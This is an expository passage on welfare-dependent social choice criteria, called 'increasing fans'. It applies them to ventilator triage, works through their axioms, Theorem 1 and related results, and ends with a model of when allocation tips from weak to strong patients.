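### The consistency requirement

Echenique and colleagues avoid the switch by letting the set of permitted weights change with welfare. They write Π(v) for the set that applies when aggregate welfare is v. The welfare level that the planner uses to choose the weights must equal the level that those weights produce:

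v = min { π₁x₁ + π₂x₂ : (π₁, π₂) in Π(v) }

The right-hand side is the earlier formula, but v now appears on both sides, so the planner has to find a value of v that yields the same value when put into the right-hand side. Economists had already used such circular definitions to describe individual choice. In a 2006 model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, for example, people judge outcomes against what they expected, and their expectations depend on what they plan to choose. Echenique and colleagues know of no earlier use in social choice.

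To fit the triage guidance, the set of weights has to grow as welfare rises. Echenique and colleagues call this rule an increasing fan. It assigns a set of weights to each welfare level, and each set includes all the weights permitted at lower levels. Each set must also contain its own boundary and every mixture of the weights in it. The name comes from the curves that join equally good profiles on a graph, which spread out like a fan. For two people, these curves can be straight lines at low welfare, as under the utilitarian criterion, and bend more sharply as welfare rises until they resemble the right angles of maximin.

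The definition allows the set to stay the same over some or all welfare levels, so the criterion can change in a crisis but does not have to. A planner who is always utilitarian, or who always applies maximin, therefore also has an increasing fan.

### The two patients again

In the simplest example that Echenique and colleagues give, the weight on the minimum equals welfare itself. For two patients, this means that the permitted weights on each patient form a range centred on one half, with a width of v. At a welfare level of 0.4 the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. At 0 it contains only equal weights, and at 1 it contains every possible weight. The consistency requirement becomes

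v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum

Collecting the terms in v on the left gives v × (1 + mean − minimum) = mean, and so

v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum)

Inequality increases the denominator, which lowers the score. The two profiles with an average of 0.5 are therefore no longer in the same context, since (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 and (0, 1.0) scores 0.33.

The table applies the formula to the original patients and to the disaster that halves every survival chance.

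| Chances without a ventilator | Who gets it | Profile | Mean | Minimum | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | the stronger patient | (0.3, 1.0) | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.481 |
| 30% and 50% | the weaker patient | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.50 | **0.524** |
| 15% and 25% | the stronger patient | (0.15, 0.5) | 0.325 | 0.15 | **0.277** |
| 15% and 25% | the weaker patient | (0.3, 0.25) | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.268 |

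The planner gives the ventilator to the weaker patient at the original chances and to the stronger patient once the chances have halved. No fixed set of weights can produce this reversal. It happens here because the fall in welfare reduces the weight on the minimum. If the planner treats the stronger patient, halving the chances lowers that weight from 0.48 to 0.28 and the deduction for inequality from 26% of the average to 15%. The deduction for treating the weaker patient was already small, because that choice leaves the two patients nearly equal.

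The planner's choice reverses at a welfare level of one third. With fixed weights, the two choices tied when the range ran from 1/3 to 2/3, a width of one third. In this fan, the range has that width when welfare is one third, which happens when the disaster cuts the chances to 62.5% of their original values, or about 19% and 31%. The planner treats the weaker patient if the chances are higher than these and the stronger patient if they are lower.

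That point depends on how fast the set grows. Suppose the weight on the minimum equals the square of welfare, which keeps it small for longer. At the original chances of 30% and 50%, treating the stronger patient then scores 0.546 and treating the weaker one scores 0.536, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator even before the disaster. Both rules are increasing fans. Echenique and colleagues chose the simpler one for illustration, and their theory does not determine which is right. Instead of drawing a crisis line, the planner has to decide how quickly concern for the worst-off should rise with welfare, which is just as much an ethical decision.

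The scale of utility also matters more when the weights depend on welfare. A planner with fixed weights ranks the options in the same order whether survival chances are recorded as fractions or percentages. Setting the weight on the minimum equal to welfare makes sense only if welfare is measured from 0 to 1. A planner who counted years of life would first have to specify how many years correspond to each weight.

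### Why there is one solution, and how a jump can leave none

A circular definition could have several solutions or none, but a gradually growing set gives exactly one. To see why, suppose the planner guesses a welfare level for the profile (0.3, 1.0), uses it to choose the weights, and calculates the score. The table compares the gradual rule, in which the weight on the minimum equals the guess, with the rule that switches at 0.6.

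| Guessed welfare | Score under the gradual rule | Score under the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.580 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.510 | 0.65 |
| 0.48 | 0.482 | 0.65 |
| 0.59 | 0.444 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.440 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.370 | 0.30 |

A higher guess enlarges the set of weights, which can never raise the score, so the guess and the score can be equal at most once.

They must be equal somewhere if the score changes without jumps. At a guess of zero, the score is at least as large as the guess, because utilities are never negative. Once the guess exceeds the highest utility in the profile, the score must be smaller than the guess, because no weighted average can exceed the highest utility. Between these points the score has to meet the guess, and under the gradual rule it does so at 0.481. Echenique and colleagues prove the result for any number of people and any increasing fan that grows without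 jumps. (If the set shrank as welfare rose, there could be several solutions, and their definition takes the lowest.)

Under the switch, the score stays at 0.65 until the guess reaches 0.6, then drops to 0.3, so it never equals the guess. A jump does not always cause this failure. The profile (0.6, 0.5) still has a score of 0.55 because its solution lies below the line, before the jump.

A planner who wants a crisis line can approximate one by changing the weight on the minimum steeply but gradually. If the weight rises steadily from 0 at a welfare level of 0.59 to 1 at 0.61, the profile (0.3, 1.0) scores about 0.593. But every profile with a minimum below 0.59 and an average above 0.61 also scores between 0.59 and 0.61, so the planner would barely distinguish between outcomes that differ greatly for the patients.

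Comparing guesses with scores also shows why an improvement never counts as a loss under an increasing fan. Raising one person's utility can only raise the score at each guess or leave it unchanged, so the point where guess and score are equal cannot move down. For the three patients with chances of (0.1, 0.5, 1.0), raising the second patient's chance to 1.0 now increases the score from 0.37 to 0.44. This is an advantage over using the average as the context, and it partly answers the worry that a circular definition is needlessly complicated.

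### Shortages and low welfare

Real crisis standards take effect when resources run short. A 2013 National Academies planning toolkit defines the crisis care trigger as the point at which scarce resources require a move from contingency to crisis care. According to the toolkit, allocation then focuses "on the community rather than the individual".

Idaho followed this model in September 2021. It first activated crisis standards in two northern health districts, after a hospital in Coeur d'Alene asked for them. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Idaho activates Crisis Standards of Care in North Idaho* attributes the activation to a severe shortage of staff and beds. Ten days later, after a request from another health system, the department extended the standards to the whole state. An advisory committee had first checked that hospitals had used up every contingency measure. The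 standards were to stay in force until hospitals again had enough resources to give everyone the usual care. *Idaho activates crisis standards of care in three health districts* describes another activation, in which the shortages were of staff and blood.

Idaho used a switch but avoided the contradiction of the crisis line at 0.6. A hospital has the same number of ventilators whichever patient gets the last one, so the choice of patient cannot immediately end the shortage that justified it. Over time the choice can affect the shortage somewhat, since a hospital that favours patients who recover quickly will free its beds sooner. But officials can declare a crisis without first working out how the declaration will affect the outcome.

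A planner who uses aggregate welfare would sometimes disagree with them. In the two-patient example, there is one ventilator both before and after the disaster, so the shortage is equally severe and only the patients' prospects change. If their chances are 30% and 50%, a hospital that had tried everything else would have grounds for crisis standards and would treat the stronger patient, but the gradual rule favours the weaker one.

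The opposite disagreement can arise on an ordinary day. Suppose two patients with survival chances of 15% and 25% need the same liver, and a transplant would double either chance. The gradual rule gives the liver to the stronger patient, as it did with the ventilator in the disaster, even though the hospital has its usual staff and supplies. American liver allocation would normally rank the sicker candidate first. If having very sick patients is enough to make a crisis, some wards are always in crisis. Ample supplies remove the problem only when the hospital can treat everyone.

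A welfare criterion is harder to apply than one based on shortages, though it can reasonably be defended in principle on the ground that shortages matter only because they lower people's chances. A hospital can count its empty beds, but it has to estimate survival, which SOFA predicted poorly for the COVID-19 patients that Raschke and colleagues studied. Even a threshold for shortages can be hard to choose. The National Academies toolkit notes that numerical thresholds are attractive because people easily recognise them. A single case of anthrax is a clear signal, but several cases of diarrhoea in a community may need much more analysis. For such cases, the toolkit advises planners to settle in advance who will analyse the information and who will decide.

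### Whose welfare counts

Aggregate welfare also depends on which people the planner includes, so adding someone the decision doesn't affect can change who gets the ventilator. If the two patients with chances of 15% and 25% are joined by a third person who is certain to survive either way, the profiles become (0.15, 0.5, 1.0) if the stronger patient gets the ventilator and (0.3, 0.25, 1.0) if the weaker one does. The scores are now 0.393 and 0.408, so the ventilator goes to the weaker patient instead of the stronger.

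Adding someone very sick has the reverse effect. Suppose the two patients have their original chances of 30% and 50%, and a third has a 10% chance with or without the ventilator. The third patient is the worst-off whichever of the other two is treated, so the minimum is 0.1 in both cases and only the average matters. Treating the stronger patient scores 0.341 and treating the weaker one scores 0.308. The ventilator therefore goes to the stronger patient, although it would have gone to the weaker one without the third patient.

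The circular definition causes only part of the problem. Adding the healthy bystander raises welfare, and with it the weight on the minimum, but it also reduces how much the choice of patient changes the average, which would matter even if the weights were fixed. When only the two patients whose chances have halved are counted, the choice between them changes the average by five percentage points and the minimum by ten. In a community of 1,000 people whose other members are all healthy, the choice would change the average by only a hundredth of a point but would still change the minimum by ten points, so almost any weight on the minimum would favour the weaker patient.

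Public officials face a milder version of this problem when they decide how large an area a declaration should cover. The Institute of Medicine notes that a larger community can absorb more of a surge in demand, so it may take a worse tornado for that community to reach the same decision. Idaho first declared a crisis in the north of the state. When it extended the declaration statewide, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare let hospitals that were still coping continue as before. Officials could therefore declare a crisis for the whole state and leave each hospital to judge its own shortage. A planner who uses aggregate welfare has to choose one population before scoring anything, because the choice of patient that is best for the ward may not be best for the state.

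## The axioms and what they prove

The function whose weight on the minimum equals welfare is one of many increasing fans, and a planner could also use a rule outside this family. Echenique and colleagues defend the whole family with five axioms. Each axiom is a condition on how a planner ranks utility profiles, and a person can accept or reject it without seeing a formula. Theorem 1 states that a ranking meets all five conditions if and only if it comes from an increasing fan that grows without jumps, so anyone who rejects these functions has to reject at least one axiom.

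The planner can compare any two profiles, and if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Utilities are zero or positive. In the table, x ≽ y means x is at least as good as y, x ≻ y means x is better than y, and x ~ y means they are equally good. Bold **c** is the equal profile in which everyone has utility c.

| Axiom | Formal statement |
|---|---|
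| Monotonicity | If xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every person i, then x ≽ y. If xᵢ > yᵢ for every person i, then x ≻ y. |
| Strong continuity | For every x, the sets {y : y ≽ x} and {y : x ≽ y} contain their own boundaries. |
| Convexity | If x ≻ **c** and y ≻ **c**, then αx + (1 − α)y ≻ **c** for every α between 0 and 1. |
| Mixing invariance | If x ~ **c**, then αx + (1 − α)**c** ~ **c** for every α between 0 and 1. |
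| Increasing inequality aversion | If x ≻ **c**, then λx ≻ λ**c** for every λ between 0 and 1. |

The last three axioms restrict when a planner may depart from equal profiles, which Echenique and colleagues treat as an ideal.

### Improvements, small errors and lotteries

Monotonicity is a form of the Pareto principle. An outcome is no worse if nobody is worse off, and it is better if everybody is better off. If some people gain and the rest are unaffected, the planner may be indifferent. The axiom therefore allows maximin, under which (0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, 1.0) are equally good.

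Although monotonicity looks weak, it rules out a sharp crisis line. The earlier patch, which gave a score of 0.6 to every profile the line left unscored, satisfies the other four axioms but fails this one, because the score can stay the same when both patients gain.

Strong continuity requires that if a sequence of profiles approaches a limit and each profile is at least as good as x, then the limit is also at least as good as x. The same holds for "at most as good as x". Echenique and colleagues call the axiom technical, but it has a practical justification. Slight errors in measuring utility should have only a limited effect on the ranking, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) argue for a similar condition in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*.

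Leximin, a refinement of maximin, violates only this axiom. It compares the worst-off people first and, if they tie, the next worst-off. Under leximin, (0.3001, 0.5) beats (0.3, 1.0), but (0.3, 0.5) loses to it. An error in the fourth decimal place of one patient's chance could outweigh 50 percentage points of the other's. That would be a serious fault in triage, where doctors can only estimate the chances roughly.

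Convexity requires that if two profiles are each better than some equal profile, a weighted average of the two is also better than it. Echenique and colleagues argue that a planner who accepts both profiles should accept the mixture, because mixing reduces inequality, at least compared with the more unequal profile.

When profiles list survival chances, tossing a coin for the ventilator produces a mixture of the two allocations. For the patients with chances of 30% and 50%, a fair coin gives (0.45, 0.75), halfway between (0.3, 1.0) and (0.6, 0.5). Under the gradual rule, in which the weight on the minimum equals welfare, both allocations beat equal chances of 0.48. The coin toss must therefore beat equal chances of 0.48 too, and it does, with a score of 0.522. By contrast, a planner who ranked profiles by the best-off person would prefer both (1.0, 0) and (0, 1.0) to (0.9, 0.9), but would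 rank a coin toss between them, (0.5, 0.5), below (0.9, 0.9).

A planner who cares about inequality can have a reason to toss a coin rather than pick a patient directly. Suppose two patients each have a 0.3 chance of survival, which a ventilator would double. Giving it to either one scores 0.391 under the gradual rule, while a coin toss gives each a 0.45 chance and so scores 0.45. A utilitarian would be indifferent between these options. This argument for lotteries holds only if the planner evaluates the patients' chances before the toss, since afterwards one will have a 0.6 chance and the other 0.3.

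### Mixing invariance

Mixing invariance requires that if an unequal profile is exactly as good as an equal one, every profile on the straight line between them is just as good. Echenique and colleagues reason that mixing two profiles can be strictly beneficial only when both are unequal. They also find the axiom convenient because it makes the curves joining equally good profiles consist of straight pieces, which keeps the circular definition easy to solve.

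The axiom excludes some well-known rules, including the Nash product, which ranks profiles by multiplying the utilities. Under this rule, (1, 4) and (2, 2) are equally good because both have a product of 4. Their midpoint, (1.5, 3), is better because its product is 4.5. The Nash product satisfies the other four axioms.

Prioritarian sums fail in the same way. With the square root as the transformation, (1, 4) and (2.25, 2.25) both total 3, but the profile halfway between them, (1.625, 3.125), totals about 3.04. This happens whenever the weight on further gains strictly diminishes. The transformed value of a halfway utility is then greater than the average of the two original transformed values, so each person whose utility differs between the two profiles raises the halfway profile's total above 3 in this example, and above the shared total in general. The Nash product is a special case,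 since ranking positive utilities by their product is the same as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms.

Moving from (1, 4) to (2, 2) lowers the average from 2.5 to 2 and closes a gap of 3. Going halfway lowers the average by half as much and closes half the gap. If the planner is indifferent to the whole move, mixing invariance requires indifference to the first half too. A prioritarian would reply that the first half is worth more, because it raises the worse-off person from 1 to 1.5, whereas the second half helps someone who already has 1.5. Echenique and colleagues do not answer this objection in their case for the axiom, and ease of calculation is no reason for a prioritarian to accept it. Mixing invariance is probably the hardest of the five axioms to defend on ethical grounds.

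### Increasing inequality aversion

The fifth axiom produces the shift toward utilitarianism. It requires that an unequal profile that beats an equal one still beats it when both are scaled down by the same factor. Echenique and colleagues called this "downwards homotheticity" in an earlier version of their paper. A ranking is homothetic if scaling two profiles up or down by the same factor never changes their order. Utilitarianism, maximin and every other fixed set of weights have this property, as do the Nash product and the sum of square roots.

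Echenique and colleagues reject full homotheticity because they think abundance makes inequality less acceptable. Under the gradual rule, (0.2, 0.8) is worth 0.385, so equal shares of 0.41 rank higher. If all the values are halved, the unequal profile becomes (0.1, 0.4), which is worth 0.217 and ranks above equal shares of 0.205. The deduction for inequality falls from 23% of the average to 13%.

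The axiom permits this reversal but not the opposite one. Since (0.2, 0.8) beats equal shares of 0.38, (0.1, 0.4) must beat equal shares of 0.19, and it does. The axiom rules out a planner who puts a weight of 1 − v on the minimum, where v is welfare, because that planner becomes more protective of the worst-off as welfare falls. With this weight, (0.2, 0.8) scores 0.286 and beats equal shares of 0.28, but (0.1, 0.4) scores 0.118 and loses to equal shares of 0.14.

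The axiom mentions only proportional changes, but combined with the other four it also covers equal losses. Suppose a disaster takes 20 percentage points from everyone. Equal shares of 0.41 become 0.21, and (0.2, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.6), which scores 0.231. The unequal profile again ranks higher, because the planner's weights depend on how low welfare has fallen, not on how the loss was spread.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

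The theorem establishes that any ranking that satisfies the axioms comes from a continuous increasing fan, and that any such fan gives a ranking that satisfies the axioms. The first direction is harder to prove because it requires constructing the weights from the planner's comparisons alone.

The proof first finds a score for each profile. For (0.25, 0.75), monotonicity implies that an equal profile with everyone at 0.75 is at least as good, and that one with everyone at 0 is no better. Strong continuity then guarantees that some equal profile in between is exactly as good as (0.25, 0.75), and its level is the score. Under the gradual rule, this score is 0.4.

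The next step uses the set of all profiles better than (0.4, 0.4). Convexity means that this set has no dents, so by the separating hyperplane theorem, a straight line can pass through (0.4, 0.4) with the whole set on one side. With more than two people, a flat surface replaces the line. The line's equation is π₁x₁ + π₂x₂ = 0.4, where the weights add up to one and monotonicity keeps them from being negative. The weights from all such lines make up the set Π(0.4). Under the gradual rule, the curve of profiles worth 0.4 has a kink at (0.4, 0.4), so many lines fit beneath it, with weights on the first person from 0.3 to 0.7.

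One of these lines must also pass through (0.25, 0.75) for the formula to give that profile its score of 0.4. The proof gets this line from mixing invariance, which makes every profile on the segment from (0.25, 0.75) to (0.4, 0.4) equally good. The segment therefore never enters the set of better profiles, and a line along it leaves the whole set on one side. The line has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.4. The Nash product fails at this step because its curve through (2, 2) is smooth. Only the line with equal weights fits beneath that curve, and equal weights would give (1, 4) a score of 2.5 instead of 2.

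The fifth axiom makes the sets Π grow as the equal share rises. Suppose a pair of weights belongs to Π(0.2), and some profile is better than equal shares of 0.4. By the axiom, half that profile is better than equal shares of 0.2, so its average under these weights is at least 0.2. The average of the original profile is therefore at least 0.4. Because this holds for every such profile, the weights also belong to Π(0.4).

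The last step of the construction uses strong continuity to show that the sets grow without jumps. By the earlier argument, the guess and the score are therefore equal exactly once, at the level of the equal profile found in the first step.

The other direction follows from checking each axiom. For increasing inequality aversion, suppose a profile has welfare above c. Then all the weights in Π(c) give it an average above c. Halving the profile halves these averages, so they are all above c/2. The planner compares the halved profile with c/2 using Π(c/2), which is a subset of Π(c), so its welfare is also above c/2.

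Two fans that give the same ranking also assign the same score to every profile. This is because every profile is exactly as good as some equal profile, and any fan scores an equal profile at the level everyone in it shares. Squaring all the scores would keep the ranking, but the result would no longer be a fan.

A planner's judgements also determine the weights. The planner considers two patients with equal chances and decides how much one must gain to justify a loss of one percentage point for the other. Under the gradual rule, the answer is 1.5 points at a welfare level of 0.2, about 2.3 points at 0.4 and 9 points at 0.8. The answer at 0.4 is the largest weight at that level, 0.7, divided by the smallest, 0.3. Asking about each patient in turn gives both ends of the range, so a committee could work out its fan from such answers.

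### What the theorem leaves open

An increasing fan need not grow, so pure utilitarianism and pure maximin both satisfy all five axioms. A hospital committee could therefore accept every axiom and still use the same criterion in normal times and disasters.

To rule out fixed weights, the committee would need a further judgement, for example that equal shares of 0.41 are better than (0.2, 0.8) while equal shares of 0.205 are worse than (0.1, 0.4). No fixed set of weights allows both rankings. The judgement would show that the weights change, but not where or how fast.

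The axioms also do not fix the end points of the shift "from Rawlsian to utilitarian criteria as overall welfare falls" that Echenique and colleagues describe. The axioms would allow the weight on each of two patients to range from 0.4 to 0.6 at zero welfare and only from 0.3 to 0.7 at a welfare of 1, so the planner would never be fully utilitarian or fully committed to maximin. Echenique and colleagues add the two end points as separate assumptions in their ventilator model.

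The most surprising omission is that the five axioms don't require equal treatment. They allow a dictatorial rule that gives all the weight to the first patient on the list, whatever happens. They also allow a rule that counts the first patient nine times as heavily as the second. To exclude these rules, the planner needs the axiom of anonymity, which requires that swapping people's names never changes the ranking.

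Anonymity makes each set of weights symmetric. For two people, it leaves only ranges centred on one half, so the score is always a mixture of the average and the minimum. With three or more people, other scores are possible. The profiles (0.2, 0.3, 1.0) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.7) have the same average and the same minimum, so a planner who looks only at those two numbers is indifferent between them. Another planner might put a weight of 1/2 on the worst-off person, 1/3 on the next and 1/6 on the best-off. This planner scores the profiles 0.37 and 0.42, and so prefers the second. Both planners satisfy the axioms, but only the other planner gives the second-worst-off person more weight than the best-off.

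### People the decision does not affect

Many economists would add another axiom, separability, which requires the ranking to ignore the utility levels of people who fare the same under every option. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, found it unreasonable to let these "unconcerned individuals" influence the choice. In later work, they mention that separability also helps in practice, because the planner need not define the population exactly, as long as it includes everyone with something at stake.

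Fan functions generally lack this property, which is why adding a bystander could change who got the ventilator. The table compares two options for two people under the gradual rule. A third person stays at the same level under both options.

| Third person's utility | Score if the other two get (0.3, 0.9) | Score if the other two get (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.325** | 0.289 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | **0.559** |

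The best defence is that this influence is intended. Echenique and colleagues hold that ethical trade-offs depend on conditions across the whole population. If the third person stands for the rest of society, a utility of 0.1 means society is doing badly and should tolerate more inequality to raise the total. A planner who had to ignore everyone outside the dispute could not consider these conditions.

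But the defence explains only part of the reversal in the table. As with the very sick third patient earlier, when one person is fixed at 0.1, the minimum is the same under every option. The planner therefore compares the options only by their average and gives no special weight to the person at 0.3, who is still badly off. A fixed weight of 0.4 on the minimum produces the same reversal.

To isolate the effect of welfare, let the other two people get either (0.1, 0.45) or (0.2, 0.2), so that one of them is always the worst off or tied for worst off. The unequal option scores higher (0.217 against 0.200) if the third person is at 0.2, but the equal option scores higher (0.368 against 0.365) if the third person is at 1.0. With a fixed weight on the minimum, the third person's welfare would not affect which option wins here. A defender would say that a society with a healthy third member is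 better able to give up some total benefit for equality. The person who drops from 0.45 to 0.2 could object that the third person's good health helps neither of the two people affected by the choice.

A classical theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu implies that, with three or more people, a planner who accepts separability, anonymity, continuity and a strict Pareto principle (any gain for one person that leaves nobody else worse off is an improvement) must add up transformed utilities. Convexity and mixing invariance then require the transformation to be a straight line, because a strictly diminishing one fails as the square root did. Only utilitarianism satisfies all these axioms, and it gives no priority to the worst-off.

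A planner who gives up mixing invariance can keep separability and still shift toward utilitarianism. One example is the prioritarian sum that transforms each person's utility u into −e^(−3u). Under this rule, (0.2, 0.8) is as good as equal shares of 0.380, and (0.1, 0.4) is as good as equal shares of 0.217, compared with 0.385 and 0.217 under the gradual rule. The equally good equal shares for the two ventilator patients are as follows.

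| Chances without a ventilator | Treat the stronger patient | Treat the weaker patient |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 0.493 | **0.546** |
| 15% and 25% | **0.281** | 0.274 |

So this sum reproduces the switch from the weaker patient to the stronger one. It satisfies every axiom of Theorem 1 except mixing invariance, and it needs no circular definition. Its criterion depends on each person's own level of utility instead of society's. Equal losses for everyone never change its ranking, because they multiply every term by the same factor, but they can change the gradual rule's ranking. A planner who wants only the reversal in the two-patient example does not need a fan. The stronger reason for using one would be believing that society's overall condition should itself affect how much inequality is acceptable.

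### Older axioms for the two criteria

In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers derived utilitarianism and leximin from lists of axioms that differ mainly in what the planner can know about utility. Both lists include anonymity, the strict Pareto principle, and the requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on people's utilities under those two options.

Utilitarianism follows if the planner can compare gains but not levels. Formally, adding a different constant to each person's utility must leave the ranking unchanged. The ventilator example shows why this leads to adding up utilities. Under anonymity, the planner can list each profile from lowest to highest, which gives (0.3, 1.0) for treating the stronger patient and (0.5, 0.6) for treating the weaker. Subtracting 0.3 from the first position in both profiles and 0.6 from the second leaves (0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0). After reordering the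 second profile as (0, 0.2), the planner can subtract 0.2 from the second position in both, which leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, 0). The first is better by the Pareto principle. Each step removed the same total from both profiles, so the one with the larger sum had to rank higher.

The derivation of leximin assumes that only the order of utility levels is meaningful, so the planner can tell who is worse off but not whether one person's loss is larger than another's gain. Given separability, the planner must then either always favor the worse-off person in a conflict between two people or always favor the better-off person. A minimal equity axiom excludes the second rule, called leximax, and leaves leximin.

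Halving everyone's utility doesn't change the order of utility levels or which gains are larger, so neither planner has information that would justify a different choice in a disaster. Echenique and colleagues had to let the planner use absolute utility levels to make the criterion depend on welfare.

In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers report two results for a planner who can compare both levels and gains, so that the ranking does not change when the same amount is added to everyone's utility or everyone's utility is multiplied by the same positive number. The first assumes separability, a strict Pareto principle, a weak symmetry condition and at least three people. Only leximin, leximax and utilitarianism with fixed weights satisfy these conditions, which leave open how the last of these breaks ties. The second result drops separability and uses a weaker Pareto principle, continuity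 and convexity. It gives the lowest weighted average of utilities over a fixed set of weights, which is the formula the fan starts from. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already obtained that representation for choice under uncertainty.

This second result is the closest to Theorem 1. It requires the ranking to stay the same when every utility is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same number added to it, and this implies both of the less familiar axioms. For example, mixing x with **c** in equal parts means halving every utility in x and adding c/2. Doing the same to **c** leaves it unchanged, so if x and **c** are equally good, the mixture and **c** must be too. The requirement also preserves rankings when utilities are scaled up or down. Of this requirement, Echenique and colleagues keep only mixing invariance and the downward half of the scaling condition, which is enough to let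 the set of weights grow instead of staying fixed.

### A precedent in choices between lotteries

The circular part of the theory has a precedent in Faruk Gul's *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion* (1991). Gul wanted to explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between lotteries that conflicts with maximising expected utility. In his model, a person gives extra weight to disappointing outcomes, meaning those worth less than the lottery as a whole. The value of the lottery therefore depends on which outcomes are disappointing, and that depends on the value of the lottery.

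Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, write the value of a lottery as the number v that solves

v = [sum of p × u over outcomes above v + (1 + β) × sum of p × u over the rest] / [1 + β × probability of the rest]

Here p is an outcome's probability, u is its utility and β is the extra weight on disappointment. If β is zero, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Suppose β is 1 and a lottery gives utilities of 0.3 and 1.0 with equal probability. Its value is (0.5 + 2 × 0.15) / 1.5 = 0.533, which lies between the two utilities.

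Replacing the two outcomes with two patients gives the score that (0.3, 1.0) receives when the permitted weights run from 1/3 to 2/3. Halving both utilities halves the score, so the rule does not shift toward utilitarianism. In Gul's model, the circular definition determines which outcomes get extra weight, and β determines how much. In a fan, the circular definition determines how much priority the worst-off people get.

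The axioms are similar too. Gul's model satisfies betweenness, meaning that if two lotteries are equally good, any lottery between them is equally good. Mixing invariance has the same form, but it applies only when one of the two profiles gives everyone the same utility, and it averages each person's utility instead of combining probabilities.

Gul's model defines its function circularly, which can make it awkward to use. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues found a way around this when β is positive. Each possible value of v corresponds to an ordinary utility function, and they use each of these functions to find the sure payment that is as good as a given lottery. The smallest of these payments ranks lotteries in the same order as Gul's equation.

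For a continuous increasing fan, the circularity is even easier to remove. For each guessed welfare level, take the smaller of the guess and the score it produces. The largest of these numbers is the welfare of the profile. For (0.3, 1.0) under the gradual rule, guesses of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.59 give 0.40, 0.48 and 0.444, and the largest value over all guesses is 0.481, as before.

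## Ventilators: when the model switches from the weakest patients to the strongest

An example with one ventilator and two patients can't show what happens as ventilators become scarcer, so Echenique and colleagues apply their function to a whole population of patients who need a ventilator at the same time. A share α of the patients are weak and have a survival chance of L without a ventilator. The others are strong and have a higher chance, H, without one. The hospital has ventilators for a share k of all patients. A ventilator multiplies a patient's survival chance by γ, where γ is more than one and γH is at most one. In this model, a crisis gets worse when k falls or α rises.

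The numerical example uses L = 0.1, H = 0.5 and γ = 2, so a ventilator raises a weak patient's chance of survival from 10% to 20% and a strong patient's from 50% to 100%. On average, it saves 0.1 lives if a weak patient gets it and 0.5 if a strong patient does.

Under the efficient policy, the planner gives ventilators to strong patients first and to weak patients only if any are left. Under the fair policy, weak patients come first. The table shows the results for 500 ventilators and 1,000 patients, 150 of them weak (k = 0.5 and α = 0.15).

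| | Efficient policy | Fair policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak patients on a ventilator | 0 | 150 |
| Strong patients on a ventilator | 500 | 350 |
| Expected survivors among the weak | 15 | 30 |
| Expected survivors among the strong | 675 | 600 |
| Expected survivors in all | 690 | 630 |
| Lowest survival chance | 10% | 20% |

The fair policy doubles the lowest chance at a cost of 60 lives.

### Why a compromise never wins

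The planner scores a policy by a weighted mean of the average chance and the lowest chance. The weight on the lowest chance, ρ, rises continuously from 0 when welfare is 0 to 1 when welfare is 1. The welfare level that determines ρ must again equal the resulting score. Echenique and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that the score rises whenever either the average or the lowest chance rises and the other does not fall.

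Their Lemma 2 states that no policy scores higher than both the efficient and the fair policy. If a policy leaves any weak patient without a ventilator, its lowest chance is L. The efficient policy's lowest chance is also L, because there are too few ventilators for everyone. No policy has a higher average than the efficient policy, so the efficient policy scores at least as well. If a policy instead gives every weak patient a ventilator, its lowest chance is the same as the fair policy's. The fair policy gives all the remaining ventilators to strong patients, so it has the highest average of any policy that treats all the weak, and it scores at least as well.

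Treating 75 of the 150 weak patients as a compromise would save 30 fewer lives than the efficient policy. It also wouldn't raise the minimum chance of survival, because the other 75 weak patients would still have a 10% chance. If ρ equals welfare, the compromise scores 0.423, against 0.434 for the efficient policy and 0.441 for the fair one.

### The tipping share

For every supply k, there is a tipping share of weak patients below which the fair policy is best and above which the efficient policy is best (Proposition 1). The tipping share rises continuously with k and never exceeds k.

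Each supply of ventilators has only one tipping share because the efficient policy stays ahead once it catches up with the fair one. Both policies score lower as the share of weak patients rises. Average survival falls at least as fast under the fair policy, since more ventilators go to patients who gain little from them. Lower welfare also reduces the weight on the minimum, which slows the decline in both scores, but more so under the efficient policy, where the gap between the average and the minimum is wider. Additional ventilators have the opposite effect because they raise welfare, and with it the weight on the minimum, and never widen the efficient policy's lead in average survival.

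The numerical case can be solved exactly when ρ equals welfare, which makes the score equal to mean / (1 + mean − minimum). If there are enough ventilators for all the weak, but no more ventilators than strong patients, the averages are

efficient: 0.5 − 0.4α + 0.5k

fair: 0.5 − 0.8α + 0.5k

The minimums are 0.1 and 0.2, so the efficient policy wins if 0.8 times its average exceeds 0.9 times the fair policy's average. This simplifies to α > (1 + k)/8, so the tipping share is (1 + k)/8 for any k between 1/7 and 7/9. With ventilators for half the patients, the tipping share is 1.5/8, or 18.75%.

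| Share of weak patients (k = 0.5) | Average, efficient | Welfare, efficient | Average, fair | Welfare, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.690 | 0.434 | 0.630 | **0.441** |
| 18.75% | 0.675 | 0.429 | 0.600 | 0.429 |
| 25% | 0.650 | **0.419** | 0.550 | 0.407 |

When k is below 1/7, the tipping share equals k, so the planner treats the weak first whenever there are enough ventilators for all of them. As k rises from 7/9 to 27/29, the tipping share climbs from 22% to 93%, and beyond that it equals k again. With that many ventilators, the two policies differ only in whether the few patients left without one are weak or strong, so protecting the weak leads to few extra deaths.

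As in the two-patient example, these figures depend on how fast ρ rises. If ρ is the square of welfare, the tipping share at k = 0.5 is only about 10%.

### What causes the switch

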